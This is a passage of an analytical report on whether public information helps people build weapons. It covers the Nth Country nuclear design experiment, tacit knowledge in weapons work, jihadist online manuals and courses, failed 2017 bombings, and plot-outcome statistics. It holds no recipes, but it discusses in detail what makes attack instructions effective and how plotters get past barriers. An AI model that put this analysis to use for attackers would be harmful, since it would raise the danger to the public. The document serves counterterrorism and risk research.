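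Morland's article described the principle behind the hydrogen bomb. Fifteen years earlier, Livermore had begun a secret test of whether outsiders could produce a complete design, though for an atomic bomb. It was called the Nth Country Experiment because officials at the time worried about which country would be the next, or "Nth", to become a nuclear power after the first four.

The National Security Archive (2025) has published what the government has released about the project. In spring 1964 the laboratory assigned two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb that would give a small country real influence. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use open literature and unclassified computer support but had to avoid all contact with secret information. They communicated with the supervising committee only in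 writing, so that nobody could give them a hint through a facial expression.

The managers had expected the work to take a year. It took about three years of part-time work and ended in April 1967 with a hypothetical test. The device was too big for a missile but small enough for an aircraft or a truck. After the last briefing, the physicists learned that it would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's. They had chosen the harder of the two basic types of bomb, partly because it was the more interesting problem.

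Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) goes too far in concluding that any country with a library, machined metal and electronics could design a nuclear weapon. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the project's report, was asked whether any three physicists could have done it, and suggested that they could not. Livermore hired selectively, and he put these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also had help that a real group would lack. According to Nautilus, when they wanted to run a test they described it in writing, and anonymous bomb designers calculated the result and sent it back. A small country would have had to do such tests itself, and might have got them wrong.

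With those reservations, the experiment is good evidence that a few able people could rebuild the explicit part of the knowledge from the public literature of the 1960s. They would next have needed plutonium. The report estimated that a reactor and processing plants to make it would cost $60 million to build, in 1960s dollars, and about $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. The designers thought their bomb was credible without a test, but they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one.

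A terrorist group would face these obstacles long before the one Morland wrote about. It would have to steal or buy fissile material, since it could hardly produce its own. It would then have to build a working atomic bomb before the principle of the hydrogen bomb was of any use. A group in hiding also cannot set aside land for test explosions and accept the diplomatic consequences, as a state can.

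If a group did get enough material, knowing how to design and assemble the weapon could decide whether it succeeded. Selden said later in life that a terrorist bomb was possible if the group was technically very capable and had a lot of resources.

### Skill that designers acquire only by practice

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that much of what designers know is tacit. This would help explain why nuclear laboratories need such long apprenticeships, even if three newcomers could design a bomb in a library. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if all designers stopped working and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented, and anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent much of the craft.

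Part of their evidence came from the wartime project. In an article for The Independent, they recalled that physicists had expected producing the plutonium or enriched uranium to be hard and turning it into a bomb to be simple. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to go to Los Alamos because the work there would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

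*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013), an article in a CIA journal, gives further cases. When Livermore opened in 1952, its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, yet their first two tests failed, and one did not knock over the tower that held the device. However, the new laboratory was also trying out unfamiliar materials and designs, which would have raised the risk of failure for anybody. Soviet scientists had documents from Klaus Fuchs, a spy at Los Alamos, and still took four years to make their first bomb, partly because they had to build an entire nuclear industry. Pakistan reportedly received Chinese blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, but this seems to have sped up its program little.

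The Nth Country Experiment does not contradict any of this, because nobody built the device. Its designers were confident that a machine shop could have made it from their drawings, but MacKenzie and Spinardi would question whether a shop that had never handled plutonium could have done so. Frank agreed with them, and told his audiences that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts about the bomb but that understanding was much harder to transfer.

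Dennis thought that a lack of tacit knowledge would probably not stop a secret nuclear weapons programme but would make it fail more often, cost more and take longer. Equipment can also take over part of a skill. Physicists in the 1930s who wanted a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, often needed someone trained at Berkeley to build it, whereas a factory can now buy a sophisticated accelerator ready-made.

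The argument from history has the same problem here as with Kenney's militants. The blueprints gave little help, so people who read them may still have lacked the tacit knowledge needed to build a weapon.

### Threats without a bomb

Some people outside governments used public nuclear information to make threats. The U.S. Department of Justice knew of about 117 threats to set off a nuclear device made between 1970 and its 1997 study. About half included sketches, details or phrases from public sources, ranging from technical reference works to thrillers. The department knew of no one who had used published information to build a device with a nuclear yield.

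The sceptics can draw only limited support from the fact that nearly 60 people or groups had public material in hand and apparently none had a bomb. Most of these people or groups may never have tried to build one, because an extortionist only needs the police to believe in the bomb, and a convincing sketch is enough for that. The count is therefore poor evidence of how far a determined builder could have got. The information did give some uplift in these cases, since it probably made the threats more believable.

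### Where both models predict no attacks

Almost nobody outside a government can get fissile material, so the nuclear record cannot show which of the two models from the first section is right. Suppose again that 1,000 people want to carry out an attack, half know enough and a twentieth can execute the plan, but this time only one in a million can get the materials. The multiplying model then gives an expected 0.000025 attacks. Full knowledge would double the figure to 0.00005, a difference too small to observe. The scarcest-input model also predicts practically no attacks, with or without the extra knowledge, so the absence of homemade nuclear weapons is consistent with both models.

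If half of the 1,000 can get the materials, the multiplying model now gives 12.5 attacks, and full knowledge raises that to 25. The scarcest-input model gives 50 with or without full knowledge, because execution is the limit. People could observe this difference between the models' predictions.

The Federation of American Scientists, which tried to settle the *Progressive* case out of court, suggested in its 1979 brief to Warren that research on recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, could one day reveal means of destruction that nobody ought to publish. Such a weapon would not need a plutonium plant. If its makers could order what they needed from ordinary laboratory suppliers, they would not face the obstacle that made Morland's article harmless to the public, and their success would depend much more on their knowledge and skill.

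## Jihadist manuals on the Internet

A homemade bomb needs no plutonium, so knowledge could matter far more to someone building one than it did to Morland's readers. The *Cookbook* is a weak test of this because almost none of its buyers wanted to kill anyone. Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized large parts of Syria and Iraq in 2014, had more dangerous readers. They and their supporters published attack instructions online for sympathisers and urged them to act.

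### Why al-Qaeda moved its teaching online

In the 1990s al-Qaeda taught bomb-making in person. Experts ran explosives courses at camps in Afghanistan, and some of their pupils became instructors. One recruit had handled explosives in two earlier wars, but al-Qaeda's specialists still trained him further before he began to teach in 2001. Members also wrote down what they had learned in the war against the Soviet Union, in a collection called the *Encyclopaedia of Jihad*. Stenersen (2013) pointed out in *‘Bomb-Making for Beginners’* that such records usually contain less than an experienced bomb-maker knows.

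The American-led invasion of late 2001 destroyed the camps. Cruickshank and Hage Ali's *Abu Musab Al Suri* (2007) describes the usual explanation for what followed, which is that al-Qaeda had lost its training grounds and many of its leaders, so it had to inspire and steer loosely affiliated groups to stay relevant. Recruits could still travel to smaller camps in Pakistan's border areas, but they risked arrest on the way and, increasingly after 2008, American drone strikes once they arrived. Several of the teachers also died, including an Egyptian chemist who had run his own explosives camp.

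The Syrian strategist Abu Musab al-Suri had lectured since the 1990s on a different approach, in which individuals and small cells would attack on their own initiative, without any link to a central organisation that police could follow. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Suri’s Doctrines for Decentralized Jihadi Training* summarises the 1,600-page book that he released online in January 2005. In the book, he argued that states could no longer host open camps and that training should move into "every house, every quarter and every village". He wanted supporters to spread training material by every available means, especially the Internet.

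Al-Qaeda's leaders later took up the idea. In a June 2011 video, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who became the group's leader that month, urged sympathisers to attack in the countries where they lived, using the manuals and courses available online. The group now discouraged people from seeking training abroad, although Stenersen noted that such training improved their chances of success. Al-Qaeda therefore seems to have turned to written instruction because the camps had become too dangerous, not because it had found that texts taught just as well.

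### Inspire, Rumiyah and the Telegram channels

The best-known product of this period was *Inspire*, an English-language magazine that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen launched in 2010. Two Americans, Anwar al-Awlaki and Samir Khan, created it. A regular section called "Open Source Jihad" contained practical instructions, and the first issue included an article titled "Make a bomb in the kitchen of your mom".

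Conway, Parker and Looney, in *Online Jihadi Instructional Content*, counted 34 instructional guides in the 15 issues published between 2010 and spring 2016. Twelve were about bombs, more than any other subject. The rest covered subjects such as guns, computer security and the choice of targets. The editors wrote for beginners and played down the difficulty of the work. Most of the bomb guides were two or three pages long, but one from late 2014 was fifteen pages long and divided the process into many more stages. Conway and colleagues inferred that the editors wanted to make the instructions easier to follow. If so, the editors thought a lack of knowledge was holding their readers back.

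The Islamic State was slower to print instructions in English, because at first it wanted its Western supporters to come and fight in Syria and Iraq. Once travel became difficult, it urged them to attack at home. Its magazine *Rumiyah* ran for 13 issues from September 2016 to September 2017, and only five contained instructions for attacks. Reed and Ingram (2017), in *Exploring the Role of Instructional Material in AQAP’s Inspire and ISIS’ Rumiyah*, listed the subjects as knives (twice), vehicles, arson and hostage-taking. The series contained no guide to making bombs.

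The group's supporters filled the gap on Telegram, a messaging service that allowed large files and was slow to remove them. Between June and December 2017, researchers at George Washington University collected 98 English-language channels that Islamic State supporters ran mainly to distribute instructions. The channels held more than 8,000 files. Just under half of the channels offered material on making explosives, and over 70 per cent had advice on avoiding surveillance or detection. Much of the material came from other sources. Supporters reposted a US Army manual from the 1950s, a recipe from a guide for people preparing for disasters, and articles from *Inspire*, although al-Qaeda was a rival.

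These channels averaged about 99 members each, or fewer than 10,000 memberships in all. The number of people was probably much smaller, since one channel alone appeared in at least 25 versions as Telegram deleted it and its administrators restored it. This audience was tiny compared with the *Cookbook*'s two million buyers, but a far larger share of it must have sympathised with terrorism.

### A bomb-making course with homework

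A few people tried to teach online instead of just posting texts. On 20 April 2011, a user calling himself Adnan Shukri opened a course for beginners in explosives and poisons on Shumukh al-Islam, a jihadist discussion forum. He said he was passing on lessons from a better-known expert, Abdullah Dhu al-Bajadin, whose name appeared on several manuals already in circulation. Shukri posted illustrated lessons and video clips, set homework, answered questions, some by private message, and gave an exam at the end of the first part.

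Stenersen followed the public part of the course. By November users had viewed the thread more than 19,000 times, more than any other in that section of the forum. By the time the teaching ended, only 58 members had posted in it, nine of them more than ten times, and six had handed in answers to the exam. After two weeks Shukri announced that the expert had lost his Internet access, and carried on alone. On 21 May, after ten lessons, Shukri disappeared too and the course ended. Nobody outside the forum knows who the participants were or whether any of them later built anything.

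Judging by the numbers, many people were curious but very few were committed. This kind of teaching was also fragile because it depended on one or two anonymous volunteers who could disappear at any moment, a weakness that a chatbot might not share.

### Practical skill and better teaching

Kenney based his distinction between *techne* (abstract technical knowledge) and *mētis* (skill gained from experience) on five months of interviews with militants, police officers and intelligence analysts in Britain and Spain. In the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), he argued that militants could get the *techne* of bomb-making from a manual or a class, but became competent only by building bombs. He contrasted the doctors whose car bombs failed in London and Glasgow in 2007 with the less educated men who had killed 52 people on London's transport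 system two years earlier. Two of those men had trained in Pakistan.

What Kenney called *mētis* includes local knowledge as well as skill with explosives. Two veteran fighters whom al-Qaeda first chose as pilots for the attacks of 11 September 2001 could barely rent a flat in California or learn English, so the group found replacements who had lived in Germany for years. The London bombers had grown up in Britain and knew how to buy what they needed without attracting attention. Such knowledge helps people get past what this report calls the materials and execution barriers.

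Kenney also noted that militants have to practise to become good at building bombs, but each time they do, a neighbour or the police may notice. Some trainers therefore let their students handle live weapons or explosives only on the last day, which kept the group safer but left the students unskilled. Good policing can thus keep tacit knowledge hard to acquire, even if a text is perfect. Arrests also prevent attackers from learning from experience. *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy, Final Report* (2008) cites the 2004 Madrid train bombings, where careless work led investigators to the conspirators so quickly that they had little chance to use or pass on what they had learned.

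Stenersen agreed with much of this. In *The Internet: A Virtual Training Camp?* (2008) she had concluded that the Internet was a "resource bank" that sympathisers stocked and used themselves, and that al-Qaeda had made few organised efforts to train people through it. Material could also spread slowly. Militants in Iraq began using a type of armour-piercing bomb after 2005, but a video on how to make a crude version took more than five years to reach a jihadist forum.

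She was less willing than Kenney to treat the limits as permanent. By 2013 she saw more courses, which were better organised and combined text with video. She cited research on ordinary education which found that online teaching, done properly, can work as well as a classroom. She warned that individual terrorists would become a greater threat if jihadist groups ever taught as systematically as commercial distance-learning companies. In a later paper, *Improved terrorist practical learning potentials from internet-based platforms*, she argued that the material had become easier to learn from alone. Interactive teaching seemed to have become rarer, at least on unencrypted platforms, though she called it a powerful tool that jihadists had not yet fully exploited.

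The two positions are compatible. Kenney described what texts had failed to teach up to about 2010, while Stenersen asked what a patient teacher could do at a distance. Unlike a manual, a teacher can answer questions and correct a pupil's misunderstandings. But even with a remote teacher, the pupil has to make a mixture to learn how it looks or behaves when it is going wrong, so Kenney's dilemma remains.

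Two far-right bombers show that some people can teach themselves. Timothy McVeigh, who bombed Oklahoma City, picked up ideas from extremist literature and experimented on an abandoned farm. Anders Behring Breivik, whose bomb killed eight people in Oslo in July 2011, claimed to have spent 200 hours over two weeks finding and studying recipes on the Internet, then two months making the explosives. Stenersen concluded that someone with that much patience and ability does not depend on jihadist forums, because libraries and other open sources contain enough information. In her view, the forums mattered more to less dedicated people who did not know where to start. Simple guides may therefore mostly help the people least able to complete a bomb.

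In 2004 and 2005, three men in Ohio who were preparing to fight American troops in Iraq downloaded instructional videos and manuals on explosives. They could not judge the material, and one of them wanted to train new recruits with a video that was probably too advanced for any beginner. They asked a former special forces soldier for help, but he was working undercover for the FBI, and all three were later convicted. They were stopped at the execution stage, but a count of foiled plots would not show that they were caught because they had not been able to learn enough from the material.

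### Boston, 2013

On 15 April 2013 the brothers Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev set off two pressure-cooker bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon, killing three people and injuring more than 260. The attack is the strongest case for the view that a jihadist text can enable beginners to kill.

Several pieces of evidence connect the bombs with *Inspire*. emptywheel's *Inspire, Hijacking, and the Second Car* (2013) quotes an NBC News report in which federal officials said that Dzhokhar, the surviving brother, had told investigators the brothers got their instructions from the magazine. An FBI agent testified at his trial that his computer held an issue with the "kitchen" article, the Press Herald reported. The Irish Times' *Boston bombing jury told brothers used al-Qaeda instructions* describes an FBI explosives expert's testimony about the instructions that prosecutors believed the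 brothers had followed. This evidence is much stronger than in most of the *Cookbook* cases because it includes a confession, a copy of the text and a device of the kind the text described.

How much the brothers owed to the magazine is less clear. According to The Intercept (2015), *Inspire* did not explain how to make everything they built, so they must have learned some of it elsewhere. Prosecutors had an interest in stressing al-Qaeda's influence, and so did *Inspire*'s editors, who later boasted of it. Tamerlan also spent six months in Russia's North Caucasus in 2012, though there is no public evidence that anyone trained him there.

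If nobody did, Boston is a probable case of counterfactual use. The brothers had the will and could buy the materials, and the text seems to have supplied much of what they lacked. As with the *Cookbook*, other texts contained similar instructions, so the uplift from this magazine could still be small. None of the three barriers stopped this attack, but the execution barrier limited further attacks, because the police identified the brothers within days, before they could carry out another bombing.

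### Four bombs that failed in 2017

Bombers who relied on their own skill did much worse in four cases during 2017, each in a different city.

In June a man tried to blow up a homemade bomb at Brussels Central Station. He had prepared the explosive badly, and it failed to detonate properly. Soldiers shot him, and nobody else was hurt. He had overcome the materials barrier by obtaining the ingredients, and the execution barrier by carrying the device into a busy station without being caught. The knowledge barrier limited the attack. He probably lacked tacit knowledge rather than a recipe, since recipes for the same explosive were among the most common on the Telegram channels.

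The bomb that an 18-year-old left on a London Underground train at Parsons Green in September only partly exploded. It burned and injured passengers but killed no one. The authorities thought that he had either assembled the device wrongly or made the explosive poorly, and either mistake would reflect a lack of knowledge. The case is a less clear test of self-teaching than Brussels, because prosecutors told the jury he had told officials that the Islamic State trained him. If that was true, his training did not include enough practice with this kind of bomb.

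In December 2017 Akayed Ullah set off a pipe bomb in an underground passage near the Port Authority bus terminal in New York, badly injuring himself but killing nobody. He reportedly told investigators that he had followed *Inspire*, and his device matched the magazine's 2010 recipe. He acted for the Islamic State but used instructions published by a rival group. The recipe was useful to him in that he built a device with it. He too had got past the other barriers, but the knowledge barrier limited the harm. The Tsarnaevs' bombs also came from *Inspire*, so the text alone cannot explain why theirs did more harm. The brothers may have had more skill, time, luck or other sources.

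The Barcelona plot was much larger. A cell in Catalonia had bought enough ingredients for more than 200 kilograms of explosive, which shows how little the difficulty of getting materials had hindered it. In August, the explosive blew up while members were making it in a house in Alcanar, killing two of them, including the leader. The survivors gave up the bombing. Over the next day they drove a van into pedestrians in Barcelona and attacked people in Cambrils with a car and knives. The attacks killed sixteen people.

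Here too the knowledge barrier seems to have saved lives, because the cell did not know how to handle such quantities of a dangerous substance safely. The execution barrier probably contributed, since people working secretly in a house cannot take the precautions of a professional laboratory, and even a trained chemist might have had an accident. By contrast, attackers trained or directed by the Islamic State used the same type of explosive successfully in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016 and Manchester in 2017. These cases fit Kenney's argument, but they are too few to settle how much training matters, which is a question for the statistical comparisons of plots.

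In all four cities the attackers had a motive and got hold of the materials, and in three they also reached their target undetected. None of them had the skill to make the bomb work. This fits poorly with the claim that something other than knowledge holds attackers back, though more texts of the kind already in circulation would probably not have helped them much.

These four are not a representative sample, however. Bombers who fail in public attract attention, and when police arrest people who are still buying materials, it is seldom clear whether their device would have worked.

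### The switch to vehicles and knives

By 2017 many jihadists in the West had stopped trying to build bombs. In July 2016 a man drove a lorry through a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Attackers then used vehicles in Berlin that December, and in London and Stockholm the following spring. The London attacker also stabbed a policeman. The Stockholm attacker killed people with a lorry, in which police found a homemade bomb that had not exploded.

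Instructions explain little of this change. Almost every adult can drive or hold a knife, so readers had little to learn. *Inspire* had proposed using vehicles as weapons in 2010, almost six years before Nice. *Rumiyah* printed its article on the subject only in its third issue, some months after Nice, so its writers were copying the attackers. Telegram channels also circulated accounts of the Nice attack for others to study. Analysts noticed similarities between *Rumiyah*'s advice and later attacks, but Reed and Ingram warned against inferring that the advice had caused them.

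The switch suggests that bomb-making skill was scarce, since groups with reliable bomb-makers in every Western city would have had less reason to recommend kitchen knives. But the groups may have had other reasons. A person planning a simple attack buys nothing suspicious and needs little time, so the police have fewer chances to notice him. The Islamic State also lost almost nothing when such an attacker failed. Barcelona is better evidence of a shortage of skill because the cell clearly preferred bombs and changed its method only after the explosion.

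The same switch also implies that removing a manual may not prevent an attack, since a determined reader can use another method. Removing a bad manual may even lead to more deaths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people are determined to attack and all try a faulty bomb recipe. Two of the bombs work and kill ten people each, for 20 deaths. Without the recipe, all ten would have used vehicles. If eight of them had succeeded and killed five people each, 40 people would have died. If the recipe had been good enough to make eight bombs work, 80 people would have died.

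In this example, the faulty recipe saves lives because it leads attackers to try a method they cannot manage, whereas the good one doubles the death toll. The effect of a text therefore depends on its quality and on what its readers would otherwise do. The Nice attack showed that a vehicle can be as deadly as a small bomb, so removing instructions for small bombs may achieve little. But if the Barcelona cell had known how to use its 200 kilograms, it could have killed far more people than it did with a van, a car and knives. Its lack of skill did not prevent an attack, but very likely made the attack less deadly.

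### Motive and instructions

Reed and Ingram argued that governments and journalists paid too much attention to the how-to articles. In their view, instructions are of little value to a terrorist group unless it first persuades readers of its view that Muslims are under attack and violence is the only answer. Much of the practical material, which they called a bonus, was easy to find with a search engine. *Inspire*'s editor made a similar argument, mocking the magazine's enemies for fearing its practical section and writing that a Muslim needed only faith and "the simplest of tools".

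Reed and Ingram's evidence was the magazines' contents. Instructions filled a handful of pages in a typical issue, and the rest was ideology, history and praise for earlier attackers. They reasoned that if the editors had thought instructions were the most important part, they would have printed more of them. This is weak evidence, since a recipe can be short and still be the part that makes an attack possible. An editor who cannot offer readers a training camp also has reason to tell them that faith is enough.

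Al-Suri's experience supports the claim better. According to the Jamestown Foundation, he complained that many of the tens of thousands of men who had trained in Afghanistan went home with no intention of fighting. The trainees had received the hands-on teaching that Kenney considered so important, but most of them attacked nobody. Al-Suri concluded that the will to fight had to come before weapons training. He was promoting his own ideological programme, but it is hard to explain why so many trained men never became terrorists without considering motive.

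Motive may well explain most of the difference between the thousands who looked at the forum course and the very few who carried out attacks, but instructions could still add substantial danger. The bombers in Brussels and New York had motive, and with more skill they would probably have killed people. If motive and skill multiply each other's effects, a shortage of motivated people keeps total harm low, but better teaching still makes each of them more dangerous.

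Instructions can also affect motive. Stenersen found that the leader of the Ohio group had tried to join the war in Iraq before he downloaded any training material, so the manuals had not turned him into an extremist. She thought they had probably encouraged him later. Instructions may make an attack look feasible to someone who would otherwise have dropped the idea, so even a recipe too difficult for its readers could lead some of them to try.

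## Whether trained attackers do better than those who learn from texts

The bombers who failed in 2017 were too few to show how much training matters, but researchers have also compared collections of plots. If plots with a trained member succeed more often than plots without one, and nothing else about the trained people explains the difference, the texts in circulation must lack something important.

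The data only roughly separate trained attackers from those who learned from texts. Researchers seldom know what a plotter learned in a camp, so most record whether he had been a *foreign fighter*, someone who left the West to train or fight with militants. A man who carried a rifle in Bosnia therefore counts the same as a graduate of an explosives course. The comparison group includes every plotter who stayed at home, whether or not he had read a manual.

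### Hegghammer's 106 plots

In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2013), Hegghammer collected 106 jihadist attacks and foiled plots in Western Europe, North America and Australia between 1990 and 2010. At least one veteran of foreign fighting took part in 49 of them, of which 14 went ahead (29 per cent) and 8 caused deaths (16 per cent). Of the 57 plots without a veteran, 10 went ahead (18 per cent) and 4 caused deaths (7 per cent). Hegghammer tentatively concluded that a veteran's involvement made a plot about one and a half times as likely to go ahead and twice as likely to cause deaths.

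These counts are small. If police had stopped four more of the veterans' deadly plots, the rates would have been 20 against 18 per cent for attacks carried out, and 8 against 7 per cent for deadly ones. The gap in attacks carried out is 11 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 points lower for the veterans to 27 points higher. For deadly attacks the gap is 9 points, with an interval from 3 points lower to 22 points higher. If veterans made no difference, chance alone would produce gaps this large, in either direction, in about one of every four or five such datasets.

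Hegghammer cites a similar result from Marc Sageman, a former CIA officer who studied 60 plots from 1993 to 2008 and found that a veteran's involvement doubled the chance of an attack going ahead. This adds only a little support, because the two datasets cover much the same years and must share many plots.

The sources may also exaggerate the effect. Hegghammer thought the sources left out some veterans, especially in poorly documented plots. Journalists and investigators look hardest into the past of people who have killed, so they are more likely to discover a trip to Afghanistan in a deadly case than in a foiled one.

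### Later plots and American plots

Leduc (2016), in *Are returning foreign fighters dangerous?*, extended Hegghammer's data to the middle of 2015, which brought the total to 175 plots. In the extended data, the difference between plots with and without a veteran disappeared. Plotters carried out 18 of the 76 plots with a veteran and 24 of the 99 without one, or 24 per cent in each group.

Subtracting the older plots from Leduc's totals leaves 69 new ones, assuming he did not reclassify any of the old. Among these, plots without a veteran went ahead more than twice as often as plots with one. Hamid and Ariza (2022), in *Offline Versus Online Radicalisation*, also covered later years. They studied 439 people involved in 245 jihadist attacks and plots in eight Western countries from 2014 to the end of 2020, and found practically no difference.

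| Data | Carried out, with foreign-fighting experience | Carried out, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hegghammer, 1990–2010 | 14 of 49 plots (29%) | 10 of 57 plots (18%) |
| Leduc, to mid-2015 | 18 of 76 plots (24%) | 24 of 99 plots (24%) |
| Leduc minus Hegghammer, 2011 to mid-2015 | 4 of 27 plots (15%) | 14 of 42 plots (33%) |
| Hamid and Ariza, 2014–2020 | 29% of people | 28% of people |

The type of attack probably explains part of the change. Hegghammer and Nesser (2015), in *Assessing the Islamic State's Commitment to Attacking the West*, found that the Islamic State relied in those years on encouraging sympathisers to attack on their own. Learning to make bombs in a camp gives an attacker little advantage over a beginner in a knife attack.

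Leduc also found no effect on casualties, but only after he left out the three largest attacks: the World Trade Center bombing of 1993, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Madrid bombings of 2004. With those three included, cells with a larger share of veterans caused far more deaths and injuries. He had a statistical reason to exclude them, since a few extreme values can create a trend that the other cases do not share. His averages imply, however, that these three attacks caused about nine-tenths of all the casualties in the data. Someone worried about rare catastrophes can't ignore them, though three events are too few to establish a pattern. The pilots of 11 September also learned their crucial skill, flying, at American flight schools and not in a camp.

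In the United States, plotters who had fought abroad seem to have done worse than other plotters. *How dangerous are Domestic Terror Plotters with Foreign Fighter Experience?* separated the American cases from the rest of Hegghammer's data and found that plots involving a returned fighter were less likely to go ahead, and that attacks involving one were less likely to cause mass casualties. *Sometimes they come back* reached the same result with data up to 2017. In *Terrorist Displacement*, LaFree examined 468 American Islamist extremists, 57 of whom had returned from foreign conflicts. Those who had never travelled, or had tried and failed, were more likely than the returnees to carry out a successful attack.

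VICE's *Threat of ISIS fighters returning to the US is miniscule* reported that Islamic State returnees had committed none of the 22 jihadist attacks in the country between 2011 and 2018. This proves less than it seems to, because far fewer fighters had returned than officials had predicted, leaving hardly any who could have committed an attack.

### How police attention can hide an effect of training

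Both studies that found returnees less successful in the United States suggest that this is because known foreign fighters attract police attention. If so, equal success rates do not show that training is useless, because foreign experience may make a plotter more likely to be arrested but also more likely to get the weapon to work.

In a hypothetical example, half of untrained plotters escape arrest and two in five of those kill, so 20 per cent succeed overall. Trained plotters are better known to the police, so only a third escape arrest, but three in five of those kill. Their overall success rate is also 20 per cent, even though training has raised the chance that a plotter who escapes arrest will kill by half. In the terms used earlier, trained plotters face a lower knowledge barrier but a higher execution barrier.

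Looking only at attacks that went ahead removes much of this problem. In Hegghammer's data, 8 of the 14 attacks with a veteran killed somebody (57 per cent), compared with 4 of the 10 without one (40 per cent). One would expect such a difference if training taught something useful, but with only 24 attacks, one more fatal attack in the second group would have cut the gap from 17 percentage points to 7.

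The length of training may matter more than whether a person had any. Hamid and Ariza found that fighters who had spent over a year in a training location did much better than those who had stayed less than a month. They give the success rates as 80 and 25 per cent, but these appear to be ratios of completed to thwarted attacks, because Hamid and Ariza also state that 56 per cent of the long-trained group were caught. The corresponding shares who succeeded are about 44 and 20 per cent. These figures cover only part of a group of 66 foreign fighters, and they count people rather than plots, so one successful cell of several trained men counts as much as several separate plots.

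### Contacts and resolve

A year in a camp can give a recruit technical skill, but also contacts who can supply money, weapons and orders. The organisation can also choose its most capable recruits to send home. Hegghammer described a common path in which a man leaves to join a foreign war, finds himself in a camp whose leaders want to attack the West, and agrees to return home out of loyalty or under pressure from his companions. The Monkey Cage's *Jihadi Foreign Fighters* (2013), which summarises his findings, calls such returnees "entrepreneurs" who start plots. A plot with a veteran could therefore do better because he recruits and organises well, even if he knows no more about explosives than the other plotters.

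The timing of attacks also fits this account. *Foreign Fighter Returnees* examined 230 jihadists who came back to Western countries and found that most attempted attacks took place within a year of their return. An organisation that sends someone home on a mission would want him to act soon, but the loss of practical skill without use could also explain the timing.

In *The Mobilization Puzzle*, Jensen, Doody and colleagues (2023) studied 1,433 extremist crimes and plots in the United States between 1990 and 2021 and found that plots were more likely to succeed when the people behind them had denser networks of contacts. Most of these people were not jihadists, and some of the crimes were non-violent, so the finding does not depend on anything special about foreign camps.

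People who wanted to fight abroad but never got there help to separate the effect of resolve from that of training. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center, a research institute at the US military academy at West Point, identified 25 plots in Europe by such people, who carried out 8 of them (32 per cent). Hamid and Ariza's figure for actual foreign fighters is 29 per cent, but it is not strictly comparable because it counts people rather than plots. Still, would-be fighters with no camp training seem to have carried out attacks about as often as those who had it. LaFree found that Americans whom the authorities had stopped from travelling had the highest rate of involvement in domestic plots, which suggests that they were unusually determined.

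### Plotters who learned online

Another group of studies approaches the question from the other side, by asking how plotters who learned from the Internet fared. Their results conflict.

*Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers* (Gill, Corner and colleagues, 2017) examined 223 people who had been convicted of terrorist offences in the United Kingdom or had died in an attack there. Of these, 54 per cent had learned about some aspect of their plans online, and from 2012 onwards the share was 76 per cent. One in ten had used the Internet to get past a particular obstacle in planning. People who had carried out a lethal attack were more likely than the rest to have learned online.

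Among people who planned an attack, the odds of having learned online (the number who had divided by the number who had not) were 3.34 times as high for bomb plotters as for others. People who planned arson or an unarmed assault were less likely to have looked anything up. So attackers seem to have turned to the Internet when their method required knowledge they lacked. This is good evidence that attackers used online information, but not that the outcome would have been different without it.

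The same study found that attack planners who had been to training camps were also more likely to have learned online. This makes it harder to compare trained attackers with those who learned from texts, because many did both. Someone may learn the general method in a camp and later look up a detail he has forgotten or never learned. If texts help trained people most, some of the apparent effect of camp training is due to the texts.

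*Lone Actor Terrorist Use of the Internet & Behavioural Correlates* (Corner, 2014) reported that 46 per cent of people who attacked or planned to attack alone had learned through the Internet. They were younger than the others, had more often consulted bomb manuals and had more often failed to carry out an attack. *Lone Actor Terrorism and the Internet* (Gill) reported that people active online had also caused fewer deaths and injuries. The number of lone attackers did not rise steadily as the Internet spread, although a growing share of them used it. Gill and Corner took this to suggest that online sources had largely replaced older ones instead of creating new attackers.

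The largest negative association between learning or planning online and success comes from the United States. Whittaker's *The Online Behaviors of Islamic State Terrorists in the United States* covers 231 people who had acted for the Islamic State, 84 per cent of whom had learned or planned online. The odds of success for those who had were 0.19 times the odds for the rest. Since 39 per cent of the whole group succeeded, this implies that roughly a third of those who learned or planned online did, compared with about 70 per cent of the others.

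Much of that difference may come from what Whittaker counted and gaps in the records. Fewer than a third of the 231 had plotted an attack. Almost half had travelled to join the Islamic State or tried to, and Whittaker counted them as successful if they reached its territory and counted booking a flight as online planning. Most of the detail came from court files, but those who reached Syria often had no court file, and Whittaker treated missing information as a "no". A man who planned his whole journey online and reached Syria could therefore appear in the data as a successful traveller who had not used the Internet.

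### How online activity exposes plotters

Online activity can lead to failure even when the instructions are good. In Whittaker's data, online learners had about four times the odds of already being known to the security services and more than three times the odds of arrest. Some had advertised their support for the Islamic State on Facebook. In other cases, investigators obtained search histories and messages after they had already noticed the suspect, so his online activity helped convict him but had not led them to him.

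Plotters who trained in camps can still be caught through their online activity. Hamid and Ariza describe Mohamed Ouharani, who returned to France from Syria and planned a shooting. Police arrested him later, after he had searched the Internet for weapons and for an earlier attack. Several people who had embraced jihadism online were caught because the accomplice they found on social media was an informant or an undercover officer.

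Hamid and Ariza also found that 29 per cent of people radicalised mainly through personal contact completed an attack, against 12 per cent of those radicalised mainly online. The first group killed 370 people, while the second, about a third as large, killed 7. These figures concern where people were radicalised, not where they learned to make weapons, so they are weak evidence about manuals. They are consistent with the idea that trusted friends help a plotter while strangers on the Internet endanger him.

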